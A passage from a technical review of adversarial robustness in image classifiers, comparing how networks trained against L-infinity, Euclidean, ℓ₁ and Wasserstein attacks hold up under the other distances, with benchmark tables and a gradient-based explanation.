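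The distances are also far larger than any budget that trained networks are known to withstand. The smallest distance in the table, 0.8, is about 0.27 on the scale used by Wu and colleagues, which is more than 50 times their budget of 0.005. A Wasserstein budget large enough to include a small rotation would also include a huge number of changes that look nothing like a rotation.

Hu and colleagues suggest narrowing the budget to smooth movements, in which brightness travels in similar directions across the image. One way is to limit the variance of the moves in the transport plan, but this limit is not convex, so it is hard to add to existing projection methods. The usual 5×5 neighbourhoods are also an obstacle because they rule out shifts of more than two pixels. If the defender expects only shifts and rotations, training on shifted and rotated images is simpler and works well.

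Hu and colleagues did not run an L-infinity attack on their Wasserstein-trained network, so their experiment does not show whether Wasserstein training protects against such attacks.

### L-infinity training under ℓ₁ and Euclidean attacks

There is much more evidence on other pairs of distances. Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ₁ budget of 12 (the total change to all pixel values), a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The networks include two ResNet-18s from Rade and colleagues, one that Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ₁ attacks, and one that Maini and colleagues trained against all three distances. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, using the lower of the results from AutoAttack and the study's largest attack ensemble. Each test used 1,000 images.

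| Network | Trained against | ℓ₁ | Euclidean | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and colleagues | L-infinity | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | L-infinity | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Rade and colleagues | Euclidean | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ₁ | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
| Maini and colleagues | All three | 40.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |

Of the 12 networks in the pool trained against L-infinity attacks, one had zero accuracy under all three attacks. The other 11 kept 58% to 70% accuracy under Euclidean attacks with a budget of 0.5, but only 4% to 15% under ℓ₁ attacks with a budget of 12. At these budgets, L-infinity training therefore carries over well to Euclidean attacks but badly to ℓ₁ attacks. Training against ℓ₁ or Euclidean attacks carries over more evenly.

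The ranking over whole accuracy curves also changes with the distance. A network from Gowal and colleagues ranks first of the 20 for L-infinity, but 14th for ℓ₁ and 16th for the Euclidean distance.

*Auto-ART* (April 2026) reports a milder loss for ten L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, tested under several distances. Compared with their L-infinity accuracy, the networks lost 12.3 points on average across the distances and 23.5 points under the worst one. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but in the results that gap is 11.2. The four networks with published profiles were weakest against ℓ₁ attacks. The test used a single ℓ₁ attack and budgets of at most 10, so it probably understates the weakness that Scionis and colleagues measured at a budget of 12.

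Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had proved in 2019 that such trade-offs are unavoidable in a simple statistical model, where more robustness to one kind of change means less robustness to another. The contrast is even sharper for attacks that bend the image than in the ℓ₁ results. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, training on either L-infinity attacks or StAdv, which bends the image, gave almost no protection against the other.

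### The geometric reason

The gradient g of the loss explains much of this pattern. For small changes, each attacker can raise the loss by at most the following amount:

- L-infinity: (8/255) · Σ|gᵢ|
- Euclidean: 0.5 · √(Σgᵢ²)
- ℓ₁: the sum of the 12 largest |gᵢ|

The ℓ₁ attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the pixel values that matter most. No value can change by more than 1, so a budget of 12 allows at most 12 values to change by the full amount.

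L-infinity training reduces the total size of the gradient's entries, however unevenly it is distributed among them. In an invented example, an even gradient has 3,072 entries of size 1, while a spiky one has 1,000 entries of size 1, 25 of size 10, and zeros elsewhere.

| Gradient | Rise under L-infinity | Rise under Euclidean | Rise under ℓ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 96 | 28 | 12 |
| Spiky | 39 | 30 | 120 |

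If training replaced the even gradient with the spiky one, the L-infinity attack would lose more than half its effect and the ℓ₁ attack would become ten times as strong. Something like this could happen in practice, because statisticians often penalise a sum of absolute values to get a few large entries and many zeros.

The same formulas limit how badly protection against one distance can fail against another. Suppose training keeps the possible rise in loss at L for one budget. For the L-infinity budget, the gradient's entries then add up to 255/8 · L, or about 32L. If only 12 entries were nonzero, the ℓ₁ attacker could raise the loss by about 32L. The table gives the worst case for each pair, as a multiple of L.

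| Trained against | ℓ₁ | Euclidean | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Euclidean | 7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 2.3 | 8 |

Two of the columns agree with the measured accuracies. Under ℓ₁ attacks, L-infinity training has a much worse limit than Euclidean training, and its networks are far less accurate. Under L-infinity attacks, Euclidean training has a better limit than ℓ₁ training, and Rade and colleagues' Euclidean-trained network is 44.0% accurate, compared with 35.5% for the ℓ₁-trained one.

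The limits do not predict the ranking in the Euclidean column, where L-infinity training has the worse limit but most of its networks do slightly better than the ℓ₁-trained one. Real gradients are probably far less concentrated than the worst case assumes. The networks also differ in training data and method, and the formulas are exact only for very small changes.

Some networks trained only against L-infinity attacks also resist ℓ₁ attacks. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues found that three such networks by Singh and colleagues ranked near the top for every distance. One kept about 41% accuracy at an ℓ₁ budget of 40, where several other L-infinity-trained networks kept less than 9%. Relative to image size, that budget is smaller than 12 is on CIFAR-10, but the large differences between networks suggest that architecture or training details matter too.

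### Do ℓ₁ attacks need large changes to single pixels?

If spiky gradients are the problem, an ℓ₁ attack on an L-infinity-trained network should need large changes to a few pixel values. Shirian and colleagues ran capped attacks in 2026 that can be used to test this. With an ℓ₁ budget of 4, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of each attack's original successes.

On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, caps between 8/255 and 32/255 were enough, depending on the attack and the network. The attacks spread their changes more widely. In one comparison on a ResNet-18, with the total change held equal, the typical largest change fell from 0.31 to 0.06 and the effective number of altered values rose from 37 to 90.

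An L-infinity-trained transformer, XCiT-S12, behaved differently. The ℓ₁ version of Auto-PGD fooled it on 28.5% of the images it had labelled correctly, but capping the change to any single value, even at 64/255, reduced the attack's successes by more than 5%. This matches the geometric argument. L-infinity training covers ℓ₁ changes capped at 8/255 because they fit within the usual L-infinity budget, but larger changes to single values fall outside it.

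But a second attack, SLIDE, kept 97% of its successes on the same network with a cap of 64/255. On an ImageNet version of XCiT-S12, it lost none with a cap of only 4/255. SLIDE was the weaker attack on the CIFAR-10 network, so it may have missed images that the network misclassifies only after large changes. Shirian and colleagues also had to replace SLIDE's projection method when they added a cap, so the comparison does not isolate the cap's effect.

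L-infinity training helps at this smaller budget. Auto-PGD's success rate was over 96% on undefended CIFAR-10 networks but only 28.5% on the L-infinity-trained transformer. It was lower still, at about 9%, on a network trained against ℓ₁ attacks. The results at a budget of 12 are therefore poor because the protection runs out as the budget grows, not because the training makes the network worse than an undefended one.

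### What the ℓ₁ results imply for Wasserstein attacks

The ℓ₁ results can partly stand in for the missing Wasserstein tests. Moving a unit of brightness changes the image by at most two units in total, so any change within a Wasserstein budget is also within an ℓ₁ budget twice as large. On an average CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ₁ budget of 4 covers every Wasserstein change up to ε ≈ 0.0014, and a budget of 12 covers those up to ε ≈ 0.004. These ε limits are lower for brighter images because ε is a share of the image's brightness.

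A network that resists every ℓ₁ change within a budget also resists any Wasserstein change that falls within that budget. XCiT-S12, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, labels 90% of clean images correctly and about 64% under Auto-PGD at an ℓ₁ budget of 4. Wasserstein changes at ε = 0.001 fall within that budget, so if Auto-PGD found most of the harmful changes, the network's accuracy should be roughly 64% or higher under any Wasserstein attack of that size. The undefended ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 30.3% at the same ε under Wu and colleagues' strongest attack. L-infinity training therefore probably carries over to small Wasserstein attacks.

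The estimate has some weak points. Shirian and colleagues ran Auto-PGD only once per image, for 100 steps, so a full set of ℓ₁ attacks might find more errors. On an undefended network, the full ℓ₁ version of AutoAttack had a success rate 2.3 percentage points higher. The brightest images also fall outside the guarantee, even at ε = 0.001. But these effects would have to be very large to bring 64% down to 30%.

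We can conclude little about L-infinity training from this argument at ε = 0.004. The ℓ₁ accuracies of 4% to 15% are roughly a lower limit on Wasserstein accuracy, and the true figure could be much higher. An isolated spike in the gradient is less useful to a Wasserstein attacker, who has to take brightness from other pixels, whereas an ℓ₁ attacker can brighten a pixel without darkening another. But Wu and colleagues' strongest attacks move only a few pixels, which is the kind of change that L-infinity training protects against least well. Running their exact-projection attack on a standard L-infinity-trained network would settle the question.

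By the same argument, Jiang and colleagues' ℓ₁-trained network, which classified 51.7% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ₁ budget of 12, should still classify roughly half correctly at a Wasserstein ε between 0.003 and 0.004. At those two budgets, the network that Wong and colleagues trained on Wasserstein attacks scored 55.5% and 47.8%, while Wu and colleagues' own network scored 67.0% and 62.0%. Training on ℓ₁ attacks, which are much easier to compute, might therefore give about as much Wasserstein protection as the first Wasserstein training did.

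### Training against several distances at once

A defender who does not know which distance an attacker will use can train against several. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) did this with a single attack that compares an ℓ₁, a Euclidean and an L-infinity step in each round and takes the one that raises the loss most. The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under all of the attacks. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't be higher than the lowest accuracy for any single distance.

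Their network's union accuracy is therefore at most 35.5% at the budgets used by Scionis and colleagues. It has much better ℓ₁ accuracy than the L-infinity-trained networks, in exchange for lower L-infinity accuracy. Rade and colleagues' Euclidean-trained ResNet-18 beats it under all three attacks, although it was trained against only one distance. The ResNet-18 is newer, and other improvements in training may explain its lead, so this doesn't mean that training against a union is useless. But any multi-distance method should beat a good single-distance network.

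The budgets also affect which distance limits the result. *S2O*, which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy among the methods it compares on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets: 12 for ℓ₁, 0.5 for the Euclidean distance and 2/255 for L-infinity; and 12, 1.5 and 8/255, respectively. Union scores at 2/255 and 8/255 are not comparable, even with the same ℓ₁ budget.

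Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them according to the input. It reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for Maini and colleagues' method. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for their method.

Classifiers do worse when tested against a broader set of attacks. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 networks. Under the worst attack, accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends on the range of strengths, since any classifier fails once the changes are large enough. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) built a separate benchmark to test defences against attacks their designers did not foresee.

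None of these multi-distance methods trains on Wasserstein attacks. Including ℓ₁ attacks in training should still give some protection against small Wasserstein changes, because these fall within the ℓ₁ budget. It doesn't guarantee protection against the shifts, rotations and blurs that Hu and colleagues tested, because they change the image by far more than an ℓ₁ budget of 12 allows.
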